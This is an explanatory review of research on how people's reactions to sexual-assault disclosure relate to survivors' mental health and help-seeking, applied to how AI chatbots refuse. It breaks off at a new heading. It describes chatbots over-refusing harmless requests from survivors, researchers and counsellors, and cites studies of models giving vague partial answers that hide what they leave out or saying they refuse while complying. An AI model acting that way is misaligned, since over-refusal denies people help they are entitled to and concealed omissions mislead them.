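# What research on responses to disclosure implies for how AI systems refuse

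## What counts as a disclosure, a reaction and a refusal?

In trauma research, disclosure means telling someone about an experience of violence. Since the 1990s, psychologists have asked survivors of sexual assault how the people they told responded, and have found that hurtful responses are associated with worse mental health afterwards. Survivors now also confide in AI chatbots, programs that reply to messages with text from a large language model. A chatbot may respond to a disclosure with care, or it may decline to discuss it, change the subject, or give only a hotline number.

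Two fields can help answer whether those replies affect a survivor the way a dismissive friend would, but they seldom study the same people. Research on human reactions is mostly about women who survived sexual assault. Most direct tests of chatbots are about people who disclose thoughts of suicide, which also count as disclosures here.

### Who tells, and whom

*Understanding Trauma Disclosure*, a fact sheet from the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies, defines disclosure to include spoken, written and digital communication, so a typed message to a chatbot qualifies. *Disclosure of Sexual and Physical Violence* (Seifert, Strøm and colleagues, 2026) adds that disclosing differs from seeking help. A survivor may bring the subject up or answer someone else's question, and in either case may not want anything done about it.

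Most survivors tell somebody eventually. Seifert and colleagues drew on a telephone survey of 4,299 Norwegian adults, in which 81% of those who had experienced forcible rape had told someone, as had 91% of those who had experienced severe physical violence as adults. Even a single conversation with a nurse decades after the event would count. Only 26% of the people reached took part, and those willing to discuss violence with a stranger on the telephone may well be the ones who had discussed it before. *Will you be there for me?* (Campbell, Goodman‐Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a range of 67% to 80% for sexual assault, from Sarah Ullman's review of the research.

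Some kinds of violence, including partner violence, are more likely than others to stay hidden. Among the Norwegian rape survivors, 28% of those who had never feared serious injury or death had told nobody, compared with 5% of those who had feared either. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the odds of telling anyone about severe physical violence were less than half as high when a partner, parent or other relative was among the attackers as when all the attackers were strangers.

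Researchers call the person who hears a disclosure the recipient. Recipients can be informal (friends, relatives and colleagues) or formal (police, clinicians, clergy and support services). Survivors typically turn to family and friends, as Campbell and colleagues report, and many never tell a formal recipient, so the usual recipient has no training for the conversation. Even women who approach a service usually tell people close to them as well. DePrince, Dmitrieva and colleagues (2017), in *Women's Experiences of Social Reactions From Informal and Formal Supports*, recruited 228 American women who had told a formal recipient about a recent assault, and found that 74% had also told a friend and 66% a family member.

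### How researchers measure reactions

The standard instrument is the Social Reactions Questionnaire (SRQ), which Ullman, a researcher in criminology at the University of Illinois Chicago, published in 2000. It grew out of a 40-item checklist that Ullman had tried with female survivors of sexual assault. The full version lists 48 things people do or say after a disclosure, and the respondent rates how often each happened to her, from 0 (never) to 4 (always). Statistical analysis sorted 46 of the items into seven scales.

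Two of the scales are positive. The emotional support and belief scale covers comfort, listening without judgment and accepting the survivor's account. The tangible aid scale covers practical help, such as getting her to a doctor or explaining her options. The other five are negative: blaming the survivor, taking control of her decisions, distracting her from the subject, treating her differently from before, and egocentric reactions, in which the recipient's own anger or distress takes over the conversation. A low positive score does not imply a high negative one, and DePrince and colleagues point out that women commonly report both positive and negative reactions.

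Later work regrouped the negative items. Earlier studies had found that survivors experienced only some "negative" reactions as plainly hurtful, while others, such as distraction, could hurt and help at once. In their 2015 paper *Unsupported or Turned Against*, Relyea and Ullman therefore compared a single negative scale with two separate ones, and the two scales fitted the answers better. The first, turning against, covers openly hostile reactions such as blame, disbelief and avoidance. The second, unsupportive acknowledgement, covers reactions that accept that the assault happened but fail to support the survivor. Almost all the women in their sample (94%) had received reactions of this milder-looking kind.

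A 16-item short form uses the same division. In *Social reactions to disclosure and perceived social support*, Thoresen, Blix and colleagues (2025) gave a 15-item Norwegian version to 173 women who had survived a sexual assault in the previous six months and had told someone about it. The table gives one reaction of each kind, with the share of these women who had experienced it at least sometimes.

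| Group | Kind | Sample reaction | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning against | Blame | Telling her she was irresponsible or not cautious enough | 32% |
| Turning against | Stigma | Treating her differently, in a way that made her uncomfortable | 34% |
| Turning against | Infantilising | Treating her like a child, or as somehow incompetent | 19% |
| Unsupportive acknowledgement | Control | Trying to take control of what she did or decided | 48% |
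| Unsupportive acknowledgement | Distraction | Telling her to stop thinking about it | 35% |
| Unsupportive acknowledgement | Egocentric | Showing so much anger at the perpetrator that she had to calm them down | 40% |
| Positive | Emotional support | Reassuring her that it was not her fault | 85% |
| Positive | Tangible aid | Providing information and discussing options | 65% |

Scores from different studies may not be directly comparable. EMERGE, a catalogue of research measures at the University of California San Diego, prints the short form with a scale from 1 to 5, and *Online and Offline Disclosures of Unwanted Sexual Experiences* also used 1 to 5 for the long form. An average of 2 therefore means "sometimes" in one study and closer to "rarely" in another.

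The SRQ also records how often a reaction occurred, but not how much it hurt. A survivor may feel dismissed by a remark that the speaker meant kindly. This feeling is called perceived invalidation, whatever the speaker intended, and it needs its own measure. Good and bad reactions overlap even within the questionnaire. In DePrince and colleagues' analysis, being held or told that one is loved counted towards both emotional support and egocentric reactions.

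Reactions also depend on who is told. Most studies ask survivors about everyone they told as a single group, but DePrince and colleagues had women fill in the SRQ separately for informal recipients such as friends and family, for criminal justice staff, and for community services such as counsellors and hospital nurses. Depending on the item, 55% to 87% of the variation was between the same woman's ratings of different groups, though that figure includes measurement error. Informal recipients scored highest on all five negative scales. Community services gave the most emotional support, and criminal justice staff gave the least. The original seven scales also described these separate ratings better than two or three broad ones. Anyone adapting the SRQ to chatbots would do well to ask about the chatbot alone.

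Such an adaptation would have to drop some items, since a chatbot cannot hold anyone or take them to the police. A chatbot can do other things on the list as readily as a friend can, such as telling the survivor to stop talking about it or setting out her options. The *Online and Offline Disclosures* study used the questionnaire for disclosures made online, and the items were at least as consistent with one another there as they were offline (Cronbach's alpha, which measures internal consistency and has a maximum of 1, was 0.95 online and 0.90 offline). However, the instructions still refer to the reactions of "other people", and Ullman wrote the items two decades before chatbots could hold this kind of conversation.

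### Why models refuse, and in what ways

A language model first learns to continue text, and at that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Developers then train it further, partly so that it will decline requests that could lead to harm. They use example conversations, written guidelines and reward models, which are separate models that score possible replies so that training can make the high-scoring ones more likely. As *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes, this is difficult because the same words can come from someone with a harmful or a harmless purpose, and the model usually has only the words to judge by.

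Refusals also come from outside the model. Many services run a safety filter, a separate program that checks the user's message or the model's answer and blocks what it classes as unsafe. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and received a filter error instead of a reply in 2% of cases. Training a model to decline more gently doesn't help a person whose message the filter has blocked, because the model never answers it.

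A flat refusal declines and offers nothing else. The scoring rubric in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) similarly describes it as a reply that states the refusal and stops. Zheng and colleagues separate a bare "I can't answer that" from a refusal that gives its reason, but both are flat because neither gives the person anything to use. The reason can still change how the refusal comes across. Li and colleagues distinguish refusals that cite a lack of ability, cite the provider's rules or call the request itself wrong. Calling the request wrong places the obstacle with the person asking rather than with the provider, as citing its rules would.

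Redirection moves the person to another topic or source of help instead of engaging with what they said. Li and colleagues distinguish replies that only offer an alternative ("I can help with something else") from replies that provide one immediately. If a survivor asks about medical care after an assault, an offer to talk about general wellbeing is very different from a clear account of what a clinic can do, though a researcher using a coarse coding scheme might label both "alternative".

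Partial compliance means giving the safe part of what the person asked for and withholding the rest. If someone asks how to leave a violent partner and how to read that partner's private messages before going, a partially compliant reply would help with the plan for leaving and decline to help with the messages. Li and colleagues use the term similarly, for a reply that delivers a recognisable part of the task. Zheng and colleagues use it for a deliberately vague answer that sounds cooperative and gives no sign that anything is missing. People may well prefer such an answer to a refusal, but a survivor could mistake it for complete advice. Results for these vague answers may not hold for replies that are open about what they leave out.

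Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A survivor who asks what happens during a forensic examination may have to use explicit words for body parts and injuries, and a model or filter that responds only to those words could refuse. To count over-refusals, someone has to judge whether each request was harmless, which is easier for a question about hospital procedure than for one about a partner's movements.

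Referral means naming an outside service, such as a crisis line, a clinic or a legal advice centre. A chatbot can name a local service after responding to what the survivor has said, or it can give a telephone number and end the exchange instead of responding. Both are referrals, but only the second is also a redirection.

All these labels describe what a reply does, regardless of what it says it will do. Li and colleagues found that models sometimes say they refuse and then carry out the task, or do the reverse, so they coded each response by whether it did what the user asked.

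### Four situations that call for different replies

Some disclosures include no request. Campbell and colleagues note that survivors sometimes tell others simply to make sense of what happened, without intending to seek formal help. Someone who writes "my boyfriend forced me last night and I don't know what to think" isn't asking for information that a model could withhold. The model can still respond badly by declining to talk about the subject or by pressing a course of action on someone who has not asked for one. Campbell and colleagues report that survivors find it helpful when people listen without judgment and let them make their own choices. That finding is about human listeners, so applying it to a chatbot is a modest inference.

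Often the survivor adds a harmless request, such as how soon to see a doctor, what a protective order does, or how to word an email asking for time off work. The survivor is asking for what the Social Reactions Questionnaire (SRQ) calls tangible aid. The main risk is over-refusal, and a warm reply that doesn't answer the question still leaves the survivor without that aid.

Cases are harder when a disclosure comes with a request for something dangerous. A person might describe years of abuse and ask how to poison the abuser, or describe thoughts of suicide and ask how much of a medicine would be fatal. The AI system should still withhold that information, but its reply should also address the abuse or the suicidal thoughts, which a flat refusal would ignore. The danger can be less obvious. Someone who describes abuse and asks how to track their partner's phone may want to avoid that partner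 or to control them, and the account of abuse could be true in either case.

Professional work on traumatic material can look like a disclosure without being one. Campbell and colleagues interviewed 32 women about sexual assaults and the prosecutions that followed years later. A researcher who gave such transcripts to a model for coding would be submitting first-person accounts of rape. A counsellor who wants case notes summarised or a lawyer preparing a statement might do the same. These users need accurate work on the text, not condolences or a hotline number. Refusing them can delay work that survivors depend on, even though it does not turn away a survivor who is confiding in the model.

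A conversation can move from one of these situations to another. For example, a nurse may ask for help with a training handout on assault and mention, several messages later, that she was assaulted herself. The kind of reply that suited the handout request is then no longer appropriate.

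## How are reactions to disclosure linked to survivors' mental health?

Many studies have found that survivors who report more negative reactions also tend to report more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), depression and anxiety. People with PTSD relive a trauma, for instance in nightmares, avoid reminders of it, and stay constantly on guard. It is less clear how far negative reactions cause these symptoms, and why kind reactions show no matching benefit.

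### What the pooled studies found

The broadest survey of the evidence is a 2019 meta-analysis by Dworkin, Brill and Ullman, *Social reactions to disclosure of interpersonal violence and psychopathology*. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving the larger ones more weight. This one covers 51 studies of people who had survived sexual assault or other violence, with 1,871 correlations between a kind of reaction and a measure of mental health. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two things rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Each study supplied about 37 correlations on average, so they amount to far fewer than 1,871 independent tests.

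Survivors had worse mental health if they had been blamed more, had more often been told that the assault was no big deal, or had seen loved ones pull away. *Avoid these phrases when trying to help an assault survivor*, a University of Washington press release about the meta-analysis, adds that these problems lingered long after the reactions. The researchers had expected blame to appear harmful, but were surprised that some well-meant reactions appeared even worse, especially distracting the survivor or encouraging her not to think or talk about the assault. Trying to control her decisions and treating her differently also stood out. Thoresen and colleagues, describing the same results, note that treating her differently includes withdrawing from her.

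Dworkin explains the result for distraction using what clinicians know about PTSD. Painful feelings tend to fade if a person can stay with them, and pushing them away can keep them going. A friend who suggests drinks to take a survivor's mind off it therefore makes it even harder for her to stay with those feelings. Control may do harm because telling a survivor she must go to the police or have therapy takes a decision away from her when she needs to regain a sense of control. Thoresen and colleagues suggest that withdrawal can signal that other people no longer want her around, which invites shame and loneliness. These explanations are plausible, but the pooled correlations do not test them.

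Unsupportive acknowledgement includes distraction and control, so a reaction evidently need not be hostile to be associated with worse symptoms. This is relevant to chatbots because their redirections resemble distraction more than blame, although the reactions in these studies came from people.

A second meta-analysis focused on violence by people close to the survivor. In *The association between social support and posttraumatic stress symptoms*, Tirone, Orlowska and colleagues (2021) pooled 29 studies of 6,510 adults who had survived "betrayal trauma", meaning physical or sexual abuse by a caregiver or romantic partner. They also included studies of sexual assault that did not record who the attacker was, because most victims know their attacker. They averaged the correlations with a random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to differ between studies. They estimated that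 real differences between studies accounted for about 72% of the variation in the results.

Tirone and colleagues separated reactions to disclosure from general support, such as having people to rely on. In the table, a positive r means that survivors who reported more of a reaction or type of support tended to have more PTSD symptoms.

| What survivors reported | Correlations pooled | r with PTSD symptoms | 95% confidence interval |
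|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reactions to disclosure | 13 | 0.35 | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Positive reactions to disclosure | 11 | 0.04 | −0.07 to 0.15 |
| General positive support | 18 | −0.28 | −0.35 to −0.21 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a correlation of 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. Negative reactions therefore had a medium association with PTSD symptoms, and positive reactions had no detectable association. The size of the correlations varied considerably with the symptom questionnaire used, but the contrast between negative and positive reactions remained after Tirone and colleagues adjusted for this.

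This finding is weaker confirmation of the earlier meta-analysis because the two probably share some studies, and because none of the 29 studies measured negative treatment outside disclosure, such as everyday criticism or conflict. Some of the 0.35 may reflect the effect of living among critical people, regardless of how they responded to the disclosure.

### What a correlation of 0.35 means for one person

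In a hypothetical sample of 200 survivors, we could rank the women by how many negative reactions they received and split them into two groups of 100. We could then rank all 200 by the severity of their PTSD symptoms and count how many from each group fall into the more severe half.

Imagine 200 women divided into two equal groups by how many negative reactions they had received, and then divided again by how severe their symptoms were. If the correlation between the two measures were 0.35, about 61 of the 100 women who had received more negative reactions would be in the more severe half, compared with 39 of the 100 who had received fewer. If the correlation were zero, 50 women from each group would be in the more severe half. These figures assume that both measures roughly follow a bell curve. For a correlation of r, the share of the group with more negative reactions that falls in the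 more severe half is then 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians.

A correlation of 0.35 only weakly predicts any one woman's symptoms. Of those with more than the usual number of bad reactions, 39 in 100 would still have milder symptoms than most, and bad reactions explain only about 12% of the variation in symptoms (0.35 squared). Across a large population, a gap of 22 women in every 100 is substantial. Better reactions would reduce that gap only to the extent that bad reactions had caused it.

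### Do bad reactions cause the symptoms?

Bad reactions to disclosure might make survivors' symptoms worse. But severe symptoms might also provoke bad reactions, or lead a survivor to remember a clumsy remark as a cruel one. Something else, such as a more violent assault, might also cause both the bad reactions and the severe symptoms.

It helps to know how a woman was doing before an assault, but hardly any studies measure this. Orchowski and Gidycz (2015), in *Psychological Consequences Associated With Positive and Negative Responses to Disclosure*, gave symptom questionnaires to 374 women in first-year residence halls at a university in the American Midwest, before the assaults they studied. Four months later they asked about any sexual victimisation since then and, using the SRQ, how people had responded to disclosure. At seven months they measured symptoms again. Of the 297 women who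 returned both times, 45 had experienced sexual victimisation in the first four months, and 24 of those had told someone. All 24 had told a friend or other peer, two had also told a relative, and none had told the police, a counsellor or any other formal recipient.

Negative reactions correlated with four of the seven kinds of symptom at seven months: hostility, paranoia, phobic anxiety, and a sense of inadequacy around other people. The correlations were between 0.43 and 0.52. When Orchowski and Gidycz controlled for each woman's score before the assault, the links with hostility and paranoia remained. Paranoia here means suspicion of others and fear of losing one's independence, which may be an understandable response to friends who try to take over. Orchowski and Gidycz reported no significant link between negative reactions and PTSD, depression or general anxiety. Positive reactions did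 not predict any of the seven kinds of symptom.

The study was too small to rule out an effect of reactions on PTSD. With 24 women, a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to reach statistical significance. If the true correlation were 0.35, about six in ten studies of this size would fail to find a significant correlation. Some of the significant results could be due to chance, because the researchers ran many tests on very few women.

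The design also has a problem that a larger sample would not fix. Adjusting for scores from before the assault removes differences that already existed, but not differences that the assault created. A woman who was badly shaken by the assault might have drawn clumsier reactions in the following weeks and been more suspicious of people months later, without the reactions causing the suspicion. The same study has an odd result that may reflect this problem. Women who had received more negative reactions came to believe more strongly that assaults happen because of the victim's behaviour or character, which blame from friends could explain. But they also came to attribute assaults more strongly to the perpetrator, society and chance.

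Ullman's group has also followed survivors over time. Thoresen and colleagues cite one of its studies as the only longitudinal work they knew of on whether reactions affect symptoms or the reverse, and it indicated that each affects the other. If so, a bad reaction can worsen a survivor's symptoms, which then bring on more bad reactions. A correlation measured at a single moment, like the 0.35 above, would then combine both effects and overstate how much reactions alone affect symptoms.

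In their own study of 173 Norwegian women, Thoresen and colleagues examined whether reactions to disclosure still matter after accounting for how much support a woman has in general. They measured general support with seven questions, such as whether a woman had someone she trusted to talk to about personal problems. They also adjusted for age, time since the assault, earlier victimisation and features of the assault itself.

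Before adjustment, both groups of negative reactions were linked to more PTSD symptoms and to more anxiety and depression. After adjustment, unsupportive acknowledgement was still linked to more PTSD symptoms. Each extra point on its 0-to-4 frequency scale, roughly the difference between hearing such things rarely and sometimes, was associated with 0.36 more points on a symptom scale of the same length (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.57). Low general support was still clearly linked to anxiety and depression, but neither group of negative reactions was.

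In the same analysis of PTSD symptoms, the figure for "turning against" reactions fell from 0.32 to about zero (−0.05). This is weak evidence that blame is harmless, because the two groups of reactions correlated at 0.70. Women who had experienced one had usually experienced the other, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. The confidence interval, from −0.28 to 0.19, is also compatible with a modest effect in either direction.

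All these women had survived an assault in the previous six months, so they were recalling fairly recent conversations, whereas most studies ask about reactions from years earlier. However, they reported other people's reactions and their own symptoms at the same time, and Thoresen and colleagues had no information about their mental health before the assault. About 69% of the women had PTSD symptoms at a clinical level, and 91% had clinical levels of anxiety or depression. These symptoms may well have affected how they remembered what people said.

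The closest evidence to an experiment is a 2021 study by Edwards and colleagues of a programme that teaches people to respond better to disclosures of sexual and dating violence. Thoresen and colleagues report that, among participants who later experienced such violence, the programme appeared to reduce PTSD symptoms but not depression. This matches their own finding that reactions are linked more specifically to PTSD than to low mood. But because these survivors had taken the programme themselves, it may have changed what they thought about their own assault rather than how their friends treated them.

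Bad reactions probably make PTSD symptoms somewhat worse, though by less than the raw correlation suggests. The evidence that they worsen depression and anxiety is weaker, because the link did not hold after adjustment in the Norwegian study and did not appear in the small prospective one.

### Why do kind reactions show so little benefit?

Individual studies show the same imbalance as the meta-analyses. In *Social Reactions to Rape Victims*, Campbell, Ahrens and colleagues (2001) interviewed 102 rape survivors. Positive reactions such as listening and believing had a negligible overall effect on their recovery, while negative reactions such as blame were harmful.

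The review *An Attempt to Conceptualize the Phenomenon of Stigma toward Intimate Partner Violence* describes a study of partner violence in which Woerner, Wyatt and Sullivan (2019) grouped 173 people by the reactions they had received. Those with many negative and few positive reactions had the most depression and PTSD. The researchers found no difference in mental health between people with many positive and few negative reactions and people with few of either, which suggests that positive reactions were not protective.

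Positive reactions are sometimes linked to more symptoms. In Dworkin, Brill and Ullman's meta-analysis, as Tirone and colleagues report, the correlation between positive reactions and symptoms was 0.06 when researchers measured both at once and 0.00 when they measured symptoms later. In the imaginary sample of 200, a correlation of 0.06 would put 52 of the women with more positive reactions and 48 of the others in the half with more severe symptoms, which is almost no difference. Thoresen and colleagues found a clearer link. After adjustment, women's anxiety and depression scores were 0.16 points higher for each additional point on the positive reaction scale (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.29).

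This finding probably arises because people in greater distress draw more reactions of every kind. Hardly anyone takes it to mean that comfort harms people. Friends comfort someone who is visibly distressed, so comfort and symptoms rise together even if the comfort helps. This would hide a real benefit of positive reactions and exaggerate a real harm of negative ones. The Norwegian result fits this explanation because it appeared only after the researchers had adjusted for general support. Of two women with equally supportive friends, the one who gets more reassurance may be doing worse.

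Another comparison from the same study supports half of this explanation. Women who had gone to a sexual assault centre had more severe symptoms than women who had not. They had also received more positive reactions (an average of 2.4 against 1.9), but not noticeably more negative ones. So people may respond to greater distress with more kindness, but not with much more blame or control. The centre visits could also account for part of the difference in positive reactions, since the SRQ covers reactions from professionals as well as friends.

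Reactions may also affect mental health through survivors' beliefs. Many survivors come to believe that they are to blame or that nobody can be trusted, and such beliefs help maintain PTSD. Tirone and colleagues suggest that a negative reaction reinforces these beliefs, while one kind conversation is too little evidence to overturn them. Years of dependable support would be better evidence, which could explain why general support was linked to better mental health and kind reactions to disclosure were not. But this comparison has a weakness, because survivors usually rate the support they get from the people around them, and someone who feels hopeless may rate the same friends lower.

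Survivors' expectations may matter too. Orchowski and Gidycz point out that a negative response from someone close may be unexpected and therefore more distressing. By the same logic, support from a close friend would change little because the survivor expected it. If this is right, the same words should hurt less coming from someone the survivor never expected to help. The studies above do not test this prediction, because they mostly combine the reactions of everyone a survivor told.

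In the Norwegian sample, women's scores for positive reactions varied about as much as their scores for negative ones. So in that sample, at least, the lack of a correlation can't be explained by nearly everybody receiving comfort, which would have left too little variation for one to show up.

Kind reactions can still help survivors. *Disclosure of Intimate Partner Violence to Informal Social Support Network Members*, a review of research on partner violence, found that positive reactions were the most common and that survivors rated them the most helpful. A conversation can help a survivor get through an evening, or get her to a doctor, without changing her symptom score months later. Nearly all these studies measure symptoms, so they can't detect such benefits. Their results are still a reason to put avoiding harmful reactions ahead of adding more warmth.

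### Who receives worse reactions?

How people react to a disclosure seems to depend partly on the kind of assault. Peter-Hagene and Ullman compared types of sexual assault in a longitudinal study, which the review *Post-traumatic Stress Disorder in Victims of Sexual Assault With Pre-assault Substance Consumption* summarises. Survivors of very violent assaults and of assaults involving alcohol met more "turning against" reactions, such as blame and disbelief, and survivors who met more of these reactions had more PTSD symptoms. The link is easy to imagine for alcohol, since even a well-meant "were you drinking?" can imply that the survivor was at fault. The result for violent assaults is harder to interpret, because violence can cause PTSD directly and a statistical analysis may not fully separate that effect from the effect of people's reactions.

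Women with less general support also report worse reactions. In Thoresen and colleagues' sample, general support correlated at −0.41 with turning against and at −0.25 with unsupportive acknowledgement. The same unsupportive people may be responsible for both, or a hostile reaction may make a woman revise her view of how much support she has. Either way, survivors who hear more blame tend to have fewer other people to turn to.

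*Sexual orientation and sexual assault* compared lesbian, bisexual and heterosexual women and found that bisexual women received the fewest positive reactions and had higher levels of PTSD symptoms. They had also told the largest number of formal recipients and were the most likely to have told a romantic partner, so whom they told may explain part of the difference. Positive reactions are only weakly linked to symptoms elsewhere, so receiving fewer of them is unlikely to explain the higher levels of PTSD symptoms by itself.

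Support from other people may matter more for survivors of partner violence than for other survivors. Tirone and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between overall support and PTSD symptoms in studies of violence by a romantic partner, compared with −0.10 in studies with a mixture of attackers. Overall support combines general support with reactions to disclosure. One possible explanation for the difference is that abusers often isolate their partners, so each remaining friend may matter more. Another is that partner violence is more likely to be repeated. The comparison rests on nine studies of one kind and six of the other.

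### Whom the studies leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from women, and most of it from the United States. In Tirone and colleagues' meta-analysis, the average sample was 93% female, 86% of the studies were American, and only about a quarter included any men. About a third of the studies recruited undergraduates, and another third recruited people already seeking help, for instance from a shelter, a hospital or the police. Orchowski and Gidycz's students were 94% white. Thoresen and colleagues excluded the men from their study because there were only four, and 87% of the women were born in Norway to Norwegian-born parents. A man who tells a friend that his partner beats him may face a kind of disbelief that these studies barely covered.

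Culture is a larger gap in the research. Stockman, Haney and colleagues (2023), in *An ecological approach to understanding the impact of sexual violence*, examined 92 reviews covering more than 1,100 studies of adult sexual violence and its effects. None of the reviews addressed society-wide factors, such as how widely people accept rape myths. So it is unclear whether blame harms survivors more where most people would agree with it or where it comes as a shock.

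These studies also concern people who disclosed violence. They did not measure how friends or professionals react to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts, so a figure such as 0.35 should not be applied to that group.

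## Do negative reactions stop survivors from seeking help again?

A bad reaction could harm a survivor without changing her symptoms if it stops her from telling a friend, doctor or counsellor who would have helped. Interviews leave little doubt that this happens to some survivors, but few studies have measured how often. In one that did, survivors who met blame or disbelief were more likely than others to tell somebody else afterwards. Researchers often treat the deterrent effect as established. For example, the literature review in *Living through disclosure*, a 2026 study of survivors who told nurses about a sexual assault, states that disbelief, blame and dismissiveness can deter future disclosure.

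### Eight women who stopped talking

Ahrens (2006), in *Being Silenced*, studied eight of the 102 rape survivors interviewed for a larger project in Chicago in 1997 and 1998. Ahrens selected the women who had first told someone within three days of the assault, had received at least one negative reaction in those early conversations, and had then told nobody for nine months or more. The longest silence lasted 19 years.

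Ahrens sorted the reactions the eight women had received into four kinds. All eight had been blamed and had met insensitive reactions, such as doubt, minimising or a lack of sympathy. Seven had received inappropriate support, which may have been well meant. People told them to keep the rape secret, treated them as unable to look after themselves, or became so upset that the survivor had to comfort them.

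Ahrens called the remaining kind "ineffective disclosures", in which telling someone produced no help. Counsellors, churches, friends or relatives offered no support, or the police refused to take a report or to charge the attacker with rape. Three of the women went to the police, and none of their cases led to a prosecution for rape. These refusals are the nearest human counterpart to a chatbot that declines to help, and none of the SRQ's seven scales is devoted to them. But every woman in the study had also been blamed by someone, so their accounts can't show the effect of a refusal by itself.

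The women's reasons for falling silent followed three routes:

- **Doubt that help works.** Three women who had gone to formal recipients concluded that telling anyone else would be pointless. Rita (all the names are pseudonyms) had called her church's prayer line, where someone suggested that she had attracted the assault by thinking about it. The police then dismissed her complaint because she knew the men. She considered seeing a counsellor, but decided, "I'm not going to pay money to have someone blow me off."
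- **Self-blame.** Three women already felt responsible for the assault, and the reactions they met either strengthened that feeling or failed to counter it. Marie's mother told her to keep quiet, two friends blamed her, and her priest said that God was punishing her. Therese told a sympathetic friend, who took the news so badly that Therese ended up comforting her.
- **Doubt that it was rape.** Two women were unsure what to call the assault, and the people they told seemed unsure too. Karen's sister remarked that she should never have sex with anybody she didn't want to, as though she had had a choice. Karen started to use the word "rape" only about a year before the interview.

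Rita's case is especially relevant to refusals because the church and the police had put her off a service that had never turned her away. Therese's case shows that survivors can give up even when the person they tell isn't hostile.

The women linked their silence to earlier reactions without being asked, which makes it less likely that the researchers had put the idea into their heads. But they were looking back an average of 16 years, and they had other reasons to keep quiet. A brother of Vanessa's attacker threatened to burn down her mother's house and rape her sisters unless she dropped the charges. Several women had never heard of rape crisis centres, and all eight said they had felt there was nobody left to turn to.

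### What the silent women can and cannot tell us

Ahrens chose women who had received a bad reaction and then stopped talking about what happened, so the study can show that this sequence occurs and how women explain it. To show whether bad reactions make silence more likely, it would also have needed women who kept talking after bad reactions and women who stopped after kind ones.

We also can't tell from eight women out of 102 how common such silence is. Ahrens cites earlier findings that between a quarter and three-quarters of survivors get a negative reaction from at least one friend or relative. In a group of 102, that would be roughly 26 to 77 women, so the eight would be a minority of them. Some of the others may have missed the criteria only because they waited more than three days before telling anyone. But women who never spoke of the rape again were unlikely to answer a poster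 inviting them to an interview.

The sample is also too small to separate the effects of race from those of the type of assault, as Ahrens points out. All three women who went to the police were African American and had survived the most brutal assaults. Both women who doubted that their assaults were rape were White, and those assaults had involved less resistance.

Silence may not always be bad for the survivor. Ahrens suggests it could protect her from further hurtful reactions. According to *Sexual Victimization Disclosure*, a 2010 study by Ahrens and colleagues found that survivors who told nobody had worse symptoms, but a 2019 study by Carson and colleagues found no overall difference.

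*Having One Person Tell Me I Didn't Do the Wrong Thing* (Wright, Miyamoto and Anderson, 2023) reports more recent interviews, held much sooner after the assault. The five American women interviewed had undergone a forensic examination two to five months earlier. All five had felt that the nurses believed them, but several then met disbelief from relatives or the police. One woman, whose daughters refused to talk to her about the assault, said, "I won't even tell anyone anymore." She also said she lost the hope the nurses had given her when a detective in the waiting room first spoke to her.

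Good reactions could also undo the effects of bad ones. Another of the five had a poor encounter with the police on her way to the hospital, but the nurses reassured her so well that she later felt able to testify at the trial. Even the woman who had sworn never to tell anyone again said that a support worker from a victims' service had listened to her and kept her from suicide.

She said all this to a researcher, so her resolve was not absolute. An interview after a few months also can't show whether it lasted. Wright and colleagues could not reach 17 of the 27 eligible patients, and another five declined to take part, so the study may have missed the women who had withdrawn most. In *Chipped or Whole?* (2020), 45 survivors in focus groups described long-term effects of the first reactions they had received, but their recollections can't show what would have happened if those reactions had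 been kinder.

Several of the women Ahrens described as having fallen silent began to talk again after they met a professional who responded well. Natalie talked to a counsellor at a drug treatment programme who was also a rape survivor, and Linda talked to a therapist. Whether survivors get this second chance depends partly on professionals being willing to ask. *Living through disclosure* cites a study in which over 95% of mental health nurses believed that patients should not be asked about sexual trauma.

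### Some survivors look for a better listener

A fairer test would follow survivors from one conversation to the next, whatever reactions they received. Dworkin (2016) attempted something close to this in *The Process and Context of Help-Seeking After Sexual Assault*, using a survey of American students. Dworkin and Nicole Allen published a version of the analysis in 2018. The analysis covered 54 students who had had an unwanted sexual experience at least a year earlier and had told someone. They described 94 conversations, all but four with friends, relatives or other informal recipients.

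The students rated whether each recipient seemed to blame them, excuse the perpetrator, think it was not sexual assault, or disbelieve them. Dworkin averaged the four answers on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 3 (very much). The students separately rated how helpful and sensitive the recipient was, how comfortable the conversation felt, and whether they got the support they had hoped for. Dworkin then checked whether the students later told anyone else.

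Students in this sample were less likely to stop after meeting blame and disbelief, the opposite of what Ahrens's findings would suggest. For each extra point on the scale of blame and disbelief, the odds of stopping (the number who stop divided by the number who continue) were 0.16 times as high, after adjustment for the severity of the assault and the time between the assault and the conversation. If half of the students stopped after talking to someone who showed no blame or disbelief, about 14% would stop after talking to someone who scored one point higher.

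Few recipients' scores differed by as much as a full point, because most were close to the minimum. With a more typical difference of 0.3 points, the share who stopped would fall from 50% to about 37%. The estimate is also very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.95, so the 14% in the example could be anywhere from 3% to 49%. Ratings of helpfulness and sensitivity did not predict whether students continued.

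Dworkin suggests that a student who hears that her experience was not really assault may look for someone who will take it seriously, while a student whose friend believes her may already have the support she needed. If so, a survivor who stops telling people has not necessarily been silenced by a bad reaction. The dissertation cites a study consistent with this explanation, in which survivors whose friends or relatives blamed them were more likely to tell a mental health professional (Starzynski and colleagues, 2007).

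These results are compatible with Ahrens's. The students mostly described mild reactions from friends, whereas several of the Chicago women had met contempt from police officers, clergy or a counsellor. A bad reaction may also silence some survivors and send others to look for a better listener, and a study of 54 people would then detect only the net effect. A survivor's next step may depend on whether she knows of anyone else to ask. All eight of Ahrens's women thought they had nobody, while a student with many friends can easily try another. No study described here has tested this explanation.

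### Which reactions go with reporting to the police?

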